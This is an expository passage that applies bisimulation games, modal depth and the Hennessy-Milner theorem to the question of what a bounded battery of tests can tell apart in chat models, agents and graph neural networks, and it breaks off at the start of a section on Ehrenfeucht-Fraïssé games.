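# Bisimulation and Pebble Games as Measures of What a Bounded Set of Tests Can Tell Apart in AI Systems

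## How AI systems and tests are modelled

Bisimulation games and pebble games are two-player games from mathematical logic in which the players compare two structures, such as two programs or two graphs. One player, Spoiler, tries to expose a difference, and the other, Duplicator, tries to match every move. Spoiler has a winning strategy exactly when some formula of limited depth, or with a limited number of variables, is true of one structure and false of the other.

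An evaluation of an AI system is a limited set of tests, so the theorems about these games suggest a limit on what an evaluation can reveal. The core theorems are decades old, and researchers already use them to compare neural network architectures that take graphs as input. Applying them to deployed chat models and agents is mostly a proposal so far. It requires representing the AI system as a mathematical object of the kind the games compare, and each test as a formula.

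The logician Roland Fraïssé developed a back-and-forth method for comparing structures in the early 1950s, and the logician Andrzej Ehrenfeucht recast it as a game around 1960. Computer scientists reached similar ideas by asking when two programs count as the same. In 1971 Robin Milner defined when one program simulates another. Following the computer scientist Davide Sangiorgi, decomposition.al's *where simulation came from* (2025) presents this definition as a step towards bisimulation. *On observing nondeterminism and concurrency* (Hennessy and Milner, 1980) supplied a logic of observations, and David Park gave bisimulation its present form in 1981. Programs had earlier been treated as functions from inputs to outputs. In *Algebraic laws for nondeterminism and concurrency*, Hennessy and Milner objected that a program may communicate with its environment repeatedly, which such a function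 does not naturally describe. The same is true of a chatbot. *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2011) shows that modal logicians and set theorists found bisimulation at roughly the same time as computer scientists.

### Transition systems

A transition system is a set of states with labelled steps between them. Formally, it is a triple $(S, L, \to)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $L$ is the set of labels, and $\to$ is a set of triples $(s, a, s')$. Each triple in $\to$, usually written $s \xrightarrow{a} s'$, means that the system can go from state $s$ to state $s'$ by a step labelled $a$. *Hennessy-Milner Logic in CSLib, the Lean Computer Science Library* (Montesi, Peressotti and Rademaker, 2026) uses this definition for a version of the theory that the proof checker Lean has verified.

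A label is what an observer sees in one step. A state is everything about the system that affects what it can do next, and the observer may see none of it. A state can have zero, one or several steps with a given label. If it has several, the label does not determine which state comes next. To compare two systems, one places them side by side in a single transition system and compares their starting states.

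A chat model fits this scheme easily. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a conversation as an alternating list $[p_1, r_1, \dots, p_n, r_n]$ of prompts and responses, where the model samples each response from a distribution that depends on everything before it. We can take this list, the transcript so far, as the state, and a prompt with its response as the label. A step labelled $(p, r)$ leads from a transcript $c$ to $c$ with $p$ and $r$ appended, and it exists if the model can respond to $p$ with $r$ after $c$.

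The way companies serve their models supports this choice of state. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the standard interface as stateless, so the developer sends the full conversation with every request. A newer option, in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's side for a short time. With the model and its settings fixed, only the transcript changes between requests. The developer can also write some of the model's earlier replies by hand, so the states include transcripts that the model would never have produced.

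The state can include more than the visible transcript, though. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a stored conversation can also hold tool calls and their outputs. The Responses API also returns encrypted reasoning items by default, which, according to the same documentation, developers who manage the conversation by hand should pass back with the next request. Two conversations can therefore look identical to a tester who sees only prompts and replies, yet be in different states.

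Agents, meaning models that act through tools, need a richer state. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) models them as a transition system. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data.) Each state consists of the active connections, the information available to each agent, and each agent's permissions. Each step is a single protocol operation, such as listing the available tools, calling a tool or reading a resource, and is labelled with the operation's name.

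O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, divides the agent differently, into the language model and the harness, which is the ordinary program that runs around the model. The harness turns the current state $x$ into a prompt $p(x)$, and the model produces a completion $c$. The harness then computes the next state $h(x, c)$, unless it halts or runs on for ever without calling the model again. If the label is the prompt together with the completion, this is a transition system of the same shape as the chat model's, with steps

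$$x \xrightarrow{(p(x),\,c)} h(x, c).$$

The modeller decides where the agent ends and its environment begins. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) puts database contents and user preferences into a separate environment state that the agent never sees directly. The agent's own state is its interaction history, which grows by one action and one observation per step. An auditor who cares about what happens to the database would have to include it in the state as well. Abichandani and colleagues also point out that independent runs from the same history can call different tools or contradict each other, so a single state may have many possible next steps.

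A graph is already nearly a transition system. A molecule, for example, can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, where each node carries a row of bits for facts such as "this is a carbon atom". A graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each node's data from the data of its neighbours, can take such a graph as input. *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* (2026) treats every node as a state and every edge as a step that can be taken in both directions. The $i$th bit at a node determines whether the $i$th atomic property, a basic fact about a single state, is true there. Logicians call this kind of structure a Kripke model, which *Graph Learning via Logic-Based Weisfeiler-Leman Variants and Tabularization* (2025) describes as "just a labeled graph". The labels are the facts attached to the nodes. The steps have no labels because they are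 all of the same kind.

The transition system describes the AI system itself when that system is a chat model or an agent, but it describes the input when the system is a graph neural network.

### Modal formulas and modal depth

A modal formula is a statement about what can or must happen after certain steps, and it is either true or false at a given state. The building blocks are few:

- $p$, an atomic property, such as "the user has administrator rights" or "this atom is carbon";
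- $\neg\varphi$, "not $\varphi$";
- $\varphi \wedge \psi$, "$\varphi$ and $\psi$";
- $\langle a \rangle \varphi$, "some $a$-step leads to a state where $\varphi$ holds";
- $[a]\varphi$, "every $a$-step leads to a state where $\varphi$ holds".

The symbol $\top$ stands for a formula that is true everywhere, so $\langle a \rangle \top$ means only that an $a$-step is possible. "Or" can be defined using "not" and "and", and each step operator can be defined using the other and negation. For example, $[a]\varphi$ means the same as $\neg\langle a \rangle \neg\varphi$, "no $a$-step leads to a state where $\varphi$ fails". In a graph with only one kind of step, logicians drop the label and write $\Diamond\varphi$ and $\Box\varphi$.

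If a state has no $a$-steps, $[a]\varphi$ is true there for every $\varphi$. For example, an agent that cannot delete anything satisfies both "every deletion leaves a record in the log" and "no deletion leaves a record in the log".

*Preliminaries*, a thesis chapter on communicating systems and games, describes these formulas as experiments that an observer carries out on a program, so it is natural to think of a formula as a test. The operator $\langle a \rangle$ builds sequences of actions, "and" marks a point where the experiment branches, and "not" expresses that something is impossible.

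The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of step operators nested inside one another. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) computes it from the inside out. An atomic property has depth 0, negation leaves the depth unchanged, a combination of two formulas has the depth of the deeper one, and each step operator adds 1 to the depth of the formula it applies to.

Take first the formula

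$$\langle \text{login} \rangle\, \text{admin} \;\wedge\; \langle \text{reset} \rangle\, \neg\text{admin},$$

"some login leads to administrator rights, and some reset leads to a state without them". Each half has depth $1 + 0 = 1$, and the larger of 1 and 1 is 1. The formula contains two step operators, but neither sits inside the other. Now take

$$\langle \text{login} \rangle\, [\text{delete}]\, \text{logged},$$

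The formula $\langle\text{log in}\rangle[\text{delete}]\,\text{recorded}$ means "there is a way to log in after which every deletion leaves a record". The atomic property $\text{recorded}$ has depth 0, the part from $[\text{delete}]$ onwards has depth 1, and the whole formula has depth 2. Depth measures how many steps ahead one might have to look, so nothing that happens three steps away can affect whether this formula is true.

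### Test batteries

A test battery is a finite set of items, each of which a system passes or fails. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluation bodies, uses the term "automated evaluation" for the nearest thing in practice, where a program, often another language model, grades a model's responses. In the logical version, each item is a formula, and a system passes the item if the formula is true at the system's starting state.

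Suppose an item consists of a question $q$ and a grader that accepts a certain set $G$ of replies. There are at least two formulas it could stand for. One is "the system can give an acceptable reply":

$$\bigvee_{r \in G} \langle (q, r) \rangle \top.$$

The other is "the system cannot give an unacceptable one":

$$\bigwedge_{r \notin G} [(q, r)]\, \neg\top.$$

The large symbols mean a long "or" and a long "and". If replies have a maximum length, both formulas are finite, though extremely long. Both have depth 1, and a set of ten thousand such questions, each asked in a fresh conversation, still has a maximum depth of 1. An item that needs a conversation of five exchanges can reach depth 5.

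The choice between "can" and "cannot" matters because a single acceptable reply establishes the first formula, but no number of acceptable replies establishes the second. A model that samples its words also gives almost every string some tiny probability, so nearly every "can" is literally true of it and nearly every "cannot" is literally false. A modeller therefore has to ignore replies below some probability threshold or build the probabilities into the formal model.

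Two systems are indistinguishable by a battery $B$ if they get the same verdict on every item. For starting states $s$ and $t$,

$$s \sim_B t \quad\text{means}\quad \text{for every } \varphi \in B:\ \varphi \text{ is true at } s \text{ exactly when it is true at } t.$$

A battery of tests distinguishes two systems if one passes an item that the other fails, even if their scores are equal. For example, with ten items, one system can fail the first two and another the last two, and both score 80%. A battery with $n$ items sorts all possible systems into at most $2^n$ groups, one for each pattern of passes and fails. Adding items can split these groups but cannot merge them.

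One can also limit the length of the interaction instead of listing items. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) does this for AI "personality clones". It counts two clones as equivalent at level $k$ if no judge can tell them apart within $k$ exchanges. Allowing more exchanges can make this standard stricter but never looser. The paper calls its use of the formal theory a "disciplined analogy", which also fairly describes most attempts to apply these ideas to language models.

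### Telling two systems apart, and comparing two architectures

People sometimes mistake a result about a test battery for a result about architectures, or the reverse. A battery result is about whether two given systems get different verdicts on any test in the battery. Architecture results compare whole classes of systems, and show whether some network of one design can compute a distinction that no network of another design, however trained, can compute.

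Whether tests can tell two trained models apart is a separate question from whether one architecture is more powerful than another. Two models with the same architecture and different training may differ on the first item of a battery, and this difference is not evidence about the architecture. One architecture may also be strictly more powerful than another even though two particular trained models, one of each, pass exactly the same items.

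The AI system also has a different role in each question. In the battery question, formulas test the system. In the architecture question, at least for graph neural networks, the network tests the input graph, as a formula would. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) makes this parallel exact by treating a modal formula as a node classifier, which is a function that takes a graph with one node marked and returns true or false. A graph neural network can also compute such a function, so one can ask which classifiers a given design can compute and which formulas match them.

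Even for architectures, separating every pair of inputs that another architecture can separate is weaker than computing every classifier that it can compute. *Preliminaries* makes the same distinction for logics, between distinctiveness and expressiveness, and gives a simple example. Adding the formula $\top$ to an empty set of formulas lets the set express something new, but the set still cannot separate anything.

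### Agents P and Q

In a simple example, agent P opens a file and can then either save it or discard it. Agent Q also opens a file, but the opening step determines which of those two actions Q can take next. For example, a file server might grant Q permission to save or permission to discard, never both, and show the same "file opened" message either way.

```
P:   start --open--> open file --save-----> saved
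                     open file --discard--> discarded

Q:   start --open--> can only save ------save-----> saved
     start --open--> can only discard ---discard--> discarded
```

P has one state after opening, and Q has two. Q's starting state therefore has two steps labelled "open", and the label alone does not show which one Q took.

A trace is the sequence of action labels seen in one run. If we count unfinished runs, P has four traces: the empty one, "open", "open, save" and "open, discard". Q has the same four, so listing every trace each agent can produce would not distinguish them.

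P and Q are a classic pair in the theory of concurrent programs. *Preliminaries* illustrates them with two philosophers who need a fork to eat. In Q's version, one philosopher takes the fork and nobody outside can see which one. In P's version, they take it together and let the environment choose who eats.

A natural first battery has two formulas, $\langle \text{open} \rangle \langle \text{save} \rangle \top$ ("the agent can open the file and then save it") and $\langle \text{open} \rangle \langle \text{discard} \rangle \top$ ("the agent can open the file and then discard it"). P and Q both pass both, so this battery cannot tell them apart. The bisimulation game can settle whether some other formula separates them. It does not settle whether a tester could carry out the experiment that such a formula describes, which depends on what the tester can see and do.

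## The bisimulation game and modal depth

Agents P and Q have the same traces but branch at different moments, P after opening the file and Q while opening it. Comparing traces doesn't reveal this difference because a trace records only what happened in a run, while bisimulation also accounts for what else could have happened at each step.

### Bisimulation as a relation

A bisimulation is a set $R$ of pairs of states that meets three conditions. For every pair $(s, t)$ in $R$:

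1. $s$ and $t$ have the same atomic properties;
2. for every step $s \xrightarrow{a} s'$ there is a step $t \xrightarrow{a} t'$ with $(s', t')$ in $R$;
3. for every step $t \xrightarrow{a} t'$ there is a step $s \xrightarrow{a} s'$ with $(s', t')$ in $R$.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation contains them as a pair.

To prove that two systems are bisimilar, one lists pairs of states and checks each pair. Suppose a third agent, M, opens the file on one of two mirrored servers and can save or discard it on either. Like Q, M has two states after opening, but both allow saving and discarding. The list pairs the two starting states, P's "open file" state with each of M's two open states, and end states with end states. Every step from one state in a pair is matched by a step from the other, so P and M are bisimilar even though M has more states. Bisimulation does not depend on the number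 of copies of a next state, so only a game with counting would detect M's second server.

No such list exists for P and Q. It would have to pair the two starting states, and therefore also pair P's "open file" state with one of Q's two open states. But each of Q's open states lacks an action that "open file" has. This check was quick because the systems are tiny. Larger systems have far too many candidate lists to try, and the game is a way to organise the search.

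### The n-round game

Abramsky and Reggio (2024), in *An invitation to game comonads*, give the rules for a fixed number of rounds $n$. The players start from a pair of states $(s, t)$. If these already differ in an atomic property, Spoiler has won. Otherwise each round goes as follows:

1. Spoiler chooses one of the two current states and makes a step from it, with any label $a$.
2. Duplicator makes a step with the same label $a$ from the other state.
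3. The two states they have reached become the new current pair. If these differ in an atomic property, Spoiler wins.

Spoiler also wins if Duplicator has no step with the same label as Spoiler's. Duplicator wins after surviving $n$ rounds, or earlier if Spoiler has no step to make from either current state. Spoiler may switch sides between rounds. Both players see both systems in full, so Spoiler knows which of Q's two states an "open" step has reached, even though the label does not show it.

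What counts is who has a winning strategy, a plan that works against every possible reply. The states $s$ and $t$ are $n$-round equivalent, written $s \sim_n t$, if Duplicator has one for $n$ rounds. The rules translate into a definition that goes up one round at a time:

- $s \sim_0 t$ if $s$ and $t$ have the same atomic properties;
- $s \sim_{n+1} t$ if they have the same atomic properties and, for every step from either state, the other state has a step with the same label such that the two new states are $n$-round equivalent.

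P and Q have no atomic properties. In a one-round game, Spoiler can only play "open", in either P or Q, and Duplicator can always answer with "open". So the starting states are 1-round equivalent.

Spoiler has two ways to win in two rounds. The first is to stay in P. Spoiler opens the file in P, and Duplicator has to choose between Q's two open states. If Duplicator goes to "can only save", Spoiler discards in P, and if Duplicator goes to "can only discard", Spoiler saves in P. Duplicator can't match Spoiler's second move in either case.

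The second way is to change sides. Spoiler opens the file in Q and reaches the state "can only save". Duplicator must answer with P's only open state. Spoiler then switches to P and discards the file. Duplicator cannot match this because Q's current state has no "discard" step.

Each strategy can be turned into a distinguishing formula. In the first one, Spoiler's opening move becomes $\langle \text{open} \rangle$. Duplicator had two replies, and Spoiler had a refutation ready for each: $\langle \text{discard} \rangle \top$ for one and $\langle \text{save} \rangle \top$ for the other. Joining them with "and" gives

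$$\langle \text{open} \rangle \big( \langle \text{save} \rangle \top \wedge \langle \text{discard} \rangle \top \big),$$

The formula "the agent can open the file and reach a state where both saving and discarding are possible" is true of P and false of Q. Its modal depth is 2, the number of rounds Spoiler needed. The first battery for these agents had the same two actions in two separate formulas, each with its own $\langle \text{open} \rangle$. This formula tells the agents apart because its "and" comes after the opening step.

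The second strategy gives $\langle \text{open} \rangle \neg \langle \text{discard} \rangle \top$, which means "the agent can open the file and reach a state where it cannot discard the file". This formula is true of Q and false of P. Its negation comes from the change of sides in the strategy.

*Preliminaries* states the general recipe. Write $\varphi(s, t)$ for the formula that Spoiler's winning strategy produces at the pair $(s, t)$, true at $s$ and false at $t$. If the strategy is to step from $s$ to $s'$ with label $a$, then

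$$\varphi(s, t) = \langle a \rangle \bigwedge_{t \xrightarrow{a} t'} \varphi(s', t'),$$

with one part for each reply open to Duplicator. If Duplicator has no reply, the long "and" is empty and counts as $\top$. If the strategy is to move on the other side, then $\varphi(s, t) = \neg \varphi(t, s)$. (Where the two states already differ in an atomic property $p$, the formula is $p$ or $\neg p$.) Each round adds one layer of step operators, so a win within $n$ rounds gives a formula of depth at most $n$. In effect, Spoiler names a distinguishing formula bit by bit during play.

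Spoiler could tell P and Q apart without changing sides, but *Preliminaries* also has an example where the change is necessary. It carries over easily to file agents. Suppose a faulty agent is P with an extra "open" step that leads to a frozen state with no further steps. If Spoiler has to stay on one side, Duplicator can always respond, because the faulty agent has a copy of every step of P, and Spoiler has no next move after stepping into the frozen state. If Spoiler can change sides, Spoiler steps into the frozen state, Duplicator responds by opening the file in P, and Spoiler then switches to P and saves the file, which Duplicator cannot match. The corresponding formula, $\langle \text{open} \rangle \neg \langle \text{save} \rangle \top$, has to include "not". A battery of tests that only check what the agent can do, joined by "and", would miss this fault.

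### Why rounds match modal depth

The central theorem, which Abramsky and Reggio describe as classical, assumes finitely many atomic properties and finitely many labels. For any states $s$ and $t$, Duplicator has a winning strategy in the $n$-round game from $(s, t)$ exactly when $s$ and $t$ satisfy the same formulas of modal depth at most $n$.

We start with the direction from the game to the formulas. If $s \sim_n t$ and $\varphi$ has depth at most $n$, then $\varphi$ is true at both states or at neither. The proof is by induction on $n$.

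For $n = 0$, the formula is built from atomic properties using "not" and "and", so $s$ and $t$ agree on it because they agree on all atomic properties. For $n + 1$, the formula is built in the same way from atomic properties and formulas of the form $\langle a \rangle \psi$, where $\psi$ has depth at most $n$, so it is enough to show that $s$ and $t$ agree on each $\langle a \rangle \psi$. If $\langle a \rangle \psi$ is true at $s$, some step $s \xrightarrow{a} s'$ leads to a state where $\psi$ is true. If Spoiler makes that step, Duplicator's strategy gives a reply $t \xrightarrow{a} t'$ with $s' \sim_n t'$. By the induction hypothesis, $\psi$ is true at $t'$, so $\langle a \rangle \psi$ is true at $t$. The same argument works with $s$ and $t$ exchanged. The proof does not require the set of labels or properties to be finite.

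The other direction uses characteristic formulas. The characteristic formula $\chi^n_s$ describes everything about the state $s$ that can matter within $n$ rounds. At depth 0 it lists the atomic facts:

$$\chi^0_s = \bigwedge_{p \text{ true at } s} p \;\wedge \bigwedge_{p \text{ false at } s} \neg p.$$

At depth $n+1$ it adds a description of the next states:

$$\chi^{n+1}_s = \chi^0_s \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{a} \Big( \bigwedge_{s \xrightarrow{a} s'} \langle a \rangle \chi^n_{s'} \;\wedge\; [a] \bigvee_{s \xrightarrow{a} s'} \chi^n_{s'} \Big).$$

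The part with $\langle a \rangle$ means that for each $a$-step of $s$, the state being tested has an $a$-step to the same kind of state. The part with $[a]$ means that no $a$-step from the tested state leads to any other kind of state. Amadio (2025), in *Operational methods in semantics*, uses the same construction without atomic properties.

A state $t$ satisfies $\chi^n_s$ exactly when $s \sim_n t$. For $n = 0$ this is immediate. For $n+1$, the $\langle a \rangle$ part is true at $t$ if every $a$-move from $s$ to a state $s'$ has an answer from $t$ to a state $t'$ that satisfies $\chi^n_{s'}$, which by the induction hypothesis means $s' \sim_n t'$. The $[a]$ part is true at $t$ if every $a$-move from $t$ to a state $t'$ has an answer from $s$ to a state $s'$ with $s' \sim_n t'$. Together with the atomic facts, these are the conditions for Duplicator to survive $n+1$ rounds.

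The theorem follows from the characteristic formula $\chi^n_s$. The state $s$ satisfies this formula because Duplicator can survive against an identical copy of $s$ by repeating Spoiler's moves. The formula has depth at most $n$, so if $t$ agrees with $s$ on all formulas of depth at most $n$, then $t$ also satisfies $\chi^n_s$, and Duplicator survives $n$ rounds.

For agent P and two rounds, the characteristic formula, with its trivial parts left out, is

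$$\langle \text{open} \rangle \theta \wedge [\text{open}]\, \theta \wedge [\text{save}] \neg\top \wedge [\text{discard}] \neg\top,$$

where

$$\theta = \langle \text{save} \rangle \top \wedge \langle \text{discard} \rangle \top \wedge [\text{open}] \neg\top.$$

In words, the agent can at first open the file and do nothing else, and however it opens the file, it can then save or discard it but not open it again. M satisfies this, but Q does not. Any other agent that satisfies it is 2-round equivalent to P.

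### Finitely many formulas at each depth

There are infinitely many formulas of depth 2, because we can keep joining formulas with "and". But there are only finitely many up to equivalence, where two formulas are equivalent if they are true at the same states in every transition system.

The characteristic formulas explain why. At depth 0, such a formula is a choice of "true" or "false" for each atomic property, so $p$ properties allow at most $2^p$ of them. At depth $n+1$, the formula depends only on the atomic facts and on which depth-$n$ characteristic formulas occur among the next states for each label. If $c_n$ is the number of characteristic formulas at depth $n$ and there are $\ell$ labels, then

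$$c_0 \le 2^p, \qquad c_{n+1} \le 2^{\,p + \ell c_n}.$$

A state's characteristic formula is finite even if the state has infinitely many next states, because those next states share finitely many descriptions. *Propositional modal logic with implicit modal quantification* (2018) points this out for a related logic. Any formula of depth at most $n$ is equivalent to the disjunction of the characteristic formulas of the states where it is true, so there are at most $2^{c_n}$ such formulas up to equivalence.

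The number of kinds of state at a given depth can be finite but still enormous. With the three labels "open", "save" and "discard" and no atomic properties, there is one kind at depth 0. There are 8 at depth 1, one for each set of available actions, and $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, at depth 2. At depth 3, the number of kinds has about 15 million digits.

Abramsky and Reggio prove the same finiteness by translating modal formulas into first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". At a state $x$, the formula $\langle a \rangle \varphi$ becomes "there exists a $y$ such that an $a$-step leads from $x$ to $y$ and $\varphi$ holds at $y$". Modal depth becomes the number of nested quantifiers, and by a standard lemma, there are only finitely many inequivalent first-order formulas for each such number.

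The theorem can fail without the finiteness assumption. Suppose there are infinitely many atomic properties $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and one label. Let $s$ have next states $u_1, u_2, \dots$, where $u_i$ has the first $i$ properties and no others, and let $t$ have the same next states plus one more, $v$, which has all the properties. Spoiler wins in one round by stepping from $t$ to $v$, because every $u_i$ that Duplicator could choose lacks $p_{i+1}$. Yet no formula of depth 1 separates $s$ from $t$, because a formula mentions only finitely many properties. If $p_m$ is the last of them, $v$ and $u_m$ agree on every property the formula mentions. *Inquisitive bisimulation* (2018) proves a similar theorem for a modal logic that can also express questions, and its proof also needs finitely many atomic properties to build characteristic formulas.

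If each state has finitely many next states, Spoiler's strategy also yields a finite formula by the recipe above, whatever the number of labels. *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions* (2024) states the theorem for finite models, which always meet this condition, and mentions finitely many next states, atomic properties or labels as the sort of assumption that infinite models can require. A chat model with a maximum length for prompts and replies has finitely many labels, so it meets one of these conditions, if only in theory.

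According to *Graded modal logic and counting bisimulation* (2019), the match between rounds and depth also holds for graded modal logic and its counting version of the game. In both games, $n$ rounds reach only the states within $n$ steps of the start.

### One more round can always matter

No fixed number of rounds is enough for all systems. Let $C_n$ be a state from which a system can make exactly $n$ steps, all labelled $a$, before it stops. For example, $C_n$ could be the state of an agent whose harness allows $n$ more calls to the same tool.

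Compare $C_n$ with $C_{n+1}$. Spoiler has only one possible step on each side, and each round shortens both chains by one. After $n$ rounds the players have reached $C_0$ and $C_1$, and Duplicator has survived. In round $n+1$, Spoiler makes the last step from $C_1$ and Duplicator has no answer. The distinguishing formula is

$$\underbrace{\langle a \rangle \cdots \langle a \rangle}_{n+1} \top,$$

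and by the theorem no formula of depth $n$ would do. An agent that stops after 50 tool calls and one that stops after 51 therefore agree on every formula of depth 50. Adding more formulas of that depth to a battery will not help.

Long games are needed for more than finding out how long a system can run, as a family of examples in Amadio's book shows. Let $P_1$ and $Q_1$ be agents of the same shape as P and Q. For each $i$, let $P_{i+1}$ make an "open" step to a state that offers all the first steps of both $P_i$ and $Q_i$, and let $Q_{i+1}$ make an "open" step either to $P_i$ or to $Q_i$. Unlike the chains, $P_i$ and $Q_i$ have exactly the same traces for every $i$. They are $i$-round equivalent, but Spoiler wins in $i+1$ rounds. They differ only in when the branching happens, and increasing $i$ makes that difference arbitrarily deep.

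### The game without a limit

The game can also be played without a limit on rounds. Spoiler still wins by reaching a difference or leaving Duplicator without an answer, and Duplicator wins any play that goes on for ever. *Preliminaries* credits Stirling with popularising this version.

Duplicator has a winning strategy in the unlimited game exactly when the two starting states are bisimilar. If a bisimulation $R$ contains the starting pair, Duplicator can answer every move so that the new pair is also in $R$, and so never gets stuck. Conversely, if Duplicator has a winning strategy, the set of all pairs of states that can come up while Duplicator follows it is a bisimulation.

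One of the two players always has a winning strategy, so either verdict comes with evidence that someone else can check. If the states are bisimilar, the evidence is a list of pairs of states. If they are not, it is Spoiler's winning strategy or a distinguishing formula derived from it. The formula may be infinitely long, because it includes one part for each reply Duplicator could make.

By the Hennessy-Milner theorem, this cannot happen if each state has finitely many next states for each label. In that case, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas.

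One half follows from what came before. Bisimilar states are $n$-round equivalent for every $n$, so they agree on formulas of every depth. For the other half, it is enough to show that the relation "satisfies the same formulas as" is itself a bisimulation. Suppose $s$ and $t$ satisfy the same formulas and $s \xrightarrow{a} s'$. Let $t_1, \dots, t_k$ be the states that $t$ can reach by an $a$-step. If none of them satisfied the same formulas as $s'$, there would be a formula $\varphi_i$ for each $t_i$ that is true at $s'$ and false at $t_i$. But then

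$$\langle a \rangle (\varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_k)$$

would be true at $s$ and false at $t$, which contradicts the assumption. The condition on next states is what makes $k$ a finite number. There is no need here for finitely many labels or atomic properties.

*Preliminaries* notes that one can drop the condition by allowing infinitely long "and"s in formulas. This would not help with testing, since nobody can write down an infinitely long test item. Chat models do not need such formulas anyway, because if the state is the transcript and the label is a prompt with its reply, each label leads to at most one next state. Agents with hidden state may have several next states for one label, but only finitely many if their memory is finite.

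### A difference that no finite number of rounds reveals

The standard counterexample shows what goes wrong when a state has infinitely many next states. An agent starts in state $s$, and its first step, labelled $a$, silently sets a limit on how many more $a$-steps it will make. The limit can be any whole number, so the agent has one branch of every finite length. A second agent, starting in state $t$, has all the same branches and one more, in which it sets no limit and makes $a$-steps forever.

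Duplicator can survive any fixed number of rounds $n$. If Spoiler enters a finite branch, Duplicator enters the same branch on the other side and copies every move. If Spoiler enters the infinite branch, Duplicator picks a finite branch with at least $n$ steps. So $s \sim_n t$ for every $n$, and the two agents satisfy the same formulas.

Yet the two agents are not bisimilar. In the unlimited game, Spoiler enters the infinite branch, and Duplicator must reply by choosing a finite one. Spoiler always wins by continuing until that branch ends, but cannot say in advance how many rounds this will take. The first agent always stops eventually and the second might not, a difference that a safety auditor could well care about.

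The $\mu$-calculus, a richer logic that Amadio describes, can express it because it adds formulas that refer to themselves. The formula $\nu x. \langle a \rangle x$ means "there is an $a$-step to a state where this same formula is true", and it holds wherever the system can make $a$-steps forever. Putting $\langle a \rangle$ in front gives a short formula that is true at $t$ and false at $s$. No test of bounded length is equivalent to this formula, because no finite run can establish that a system will never stop.

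### Finite systems need at most N − 1 rounds

Suppose two finite systems have $N$ states in total. If Duplicator can survive $N - 1$ rounds from some pair of these states, the two states are bisimilar. Amadio proves that some finite number of rounds is enough, and a procedure called partition refinement gives the bound $N - 1$.

The procedure sorts the states into groups and keeps splitting the groups:

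1. Put two states in the same group if they have the same atomic properties.
2. Split each group so that two states stay together only if, for every label, their steps lead to the same set of current groups.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

After $n$ rounds of splitting, two states are in the same group exactly when they are $n$-round equivalent, because the splitting rule restates the definition of $\sim_{n+1}$. Each round depends only on the groups before it, so once a round changes nothing, no later round will either. The states in each group are then bisimilar.

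There is at least one group at the start, and there can never be more than $N$. Each round that changes the grouping adds at least one group, so at most $N - 1$ rounds can change it.

P and Q have nine states between them, four in P and five in Q, so the bound is eight rounds. The actual splitting goes much faster:

| Rounds of splitting | Groups | What has come apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | nothing, as there are no atomic properties |
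| 1 | 5 | the two starting states together; "open file"; "can only save"; "can only discard"; the four end states together |
| 2 | 6 | the starting state of P from the starting state of Q |
| 3 | 6 | nothing new |

The starting states separate in the second round, just as in the game. The four end states never separate, because none of them has any steps.

The bound cannot be improved in general, because a single chain of $N$ states contains both $C_{N-1}$ and $C_{N-2}$, and Spoiler needs exactly $N - 1$ rounds to tell them apart.

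For a chat model the bound is of little use, because $N$ counts every possible transcript. Conversation length gives a far better bound. If the whole transcript has to fit into a limited context, a conversation can have at most some number $T$ of exchanges, so the game can last at most $T$ rounds.

### Computer-checked proofs

Two papers from 2026 report versions of the Hennessy-Milner theorem in CSLib, a shared computer science library for the proof checker Lean. The first, by Montesi and colleagues, defines the formulas and their meaning, proves that bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas, and proves the full theorem for systems with finitely many next states per label. The proof of the harder direction, that states satisfying the same formulas are bisimilar, follows the argument given above. Labels can be of any type, so the theorem applies directly to other systems in the library,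 such as the Calculus of Communicating Systems, Milner's small language for describing concurrent programs. This first version had no atomic properties.

Girlando and Montesi (2026), in *Library-Grade Modal Logic*, rebuilt it on top of a general framework for modal logics, which cut the code specific to this logic by 67%. Their version includes atomic properties, but bisimilarity in CSLib compares only steps, so the theorem now also assumes that bisimilar states have the same atomic properties. The definition of bisimulation used here already includes that condition.

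They also work through an example of Milner's with nearly the same shape as P and Q. One vending machine takes a coin and then offers both tea and coffee. The other settles on one of the two drinks as it takes the coin. CSLib contains a proof that the machines are not bisimilar, and Girlando and Montesi add a proof that

$$[\text{coin}] \big( \langle \text{tea} \rangle \top \wedge \langle \text{coffee} \rangle \top \big)$$

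is true of the first machine and false of the second. This is the distinguishing formula for P and Q with "every" in place of "some" at the first step, and for these machines either version works. The Hennessy-Milner theorem in both papers is the one about bisimilarity itself, with no count of rounds and no limit on modal depth.

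## Pebble games and counting

Modal depth limits how many steps ahead a formula can describe. Formulas can also be limited in how many variables they use, whether they can express counts, and how long they are. Each of these limits affects which differences a set of formulas can detect, and each has its own comparison game. Most of these games are for first-order logic, whose formulas can refer to any element of a structure, including states unreachable from the current state.

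In the graph examples below, the variables $x, y, z$ stand for nodes, and $E(x, y)$ means that an edge joins $x$ and $y$. The quantifier $\exists x$ means "there is a node $x$ such that", and $\forall x$ means "for every node $x$".

### The Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé game

The quantifier rank of a formula is the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another. It corresponds to the number of rounds in the Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé game, which Spoiler and Duplicator play on two structures $A$ and $B$. In each of $n$ rounds, Spoiler picks any element of either structure, and Duplicator picks an element of the other. After the last round, the players have picked $a_1, \dots, a_n$ from $A$ and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ from $B$. Duplicator wins if the two lists match: $a_i = a_j$ exactly when $b_i = b_j$, an edge joins $a_i$ and $a_j$ exactly when an edge joins $b_i$ and $b_j$, and likewise for every other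 relation and property.

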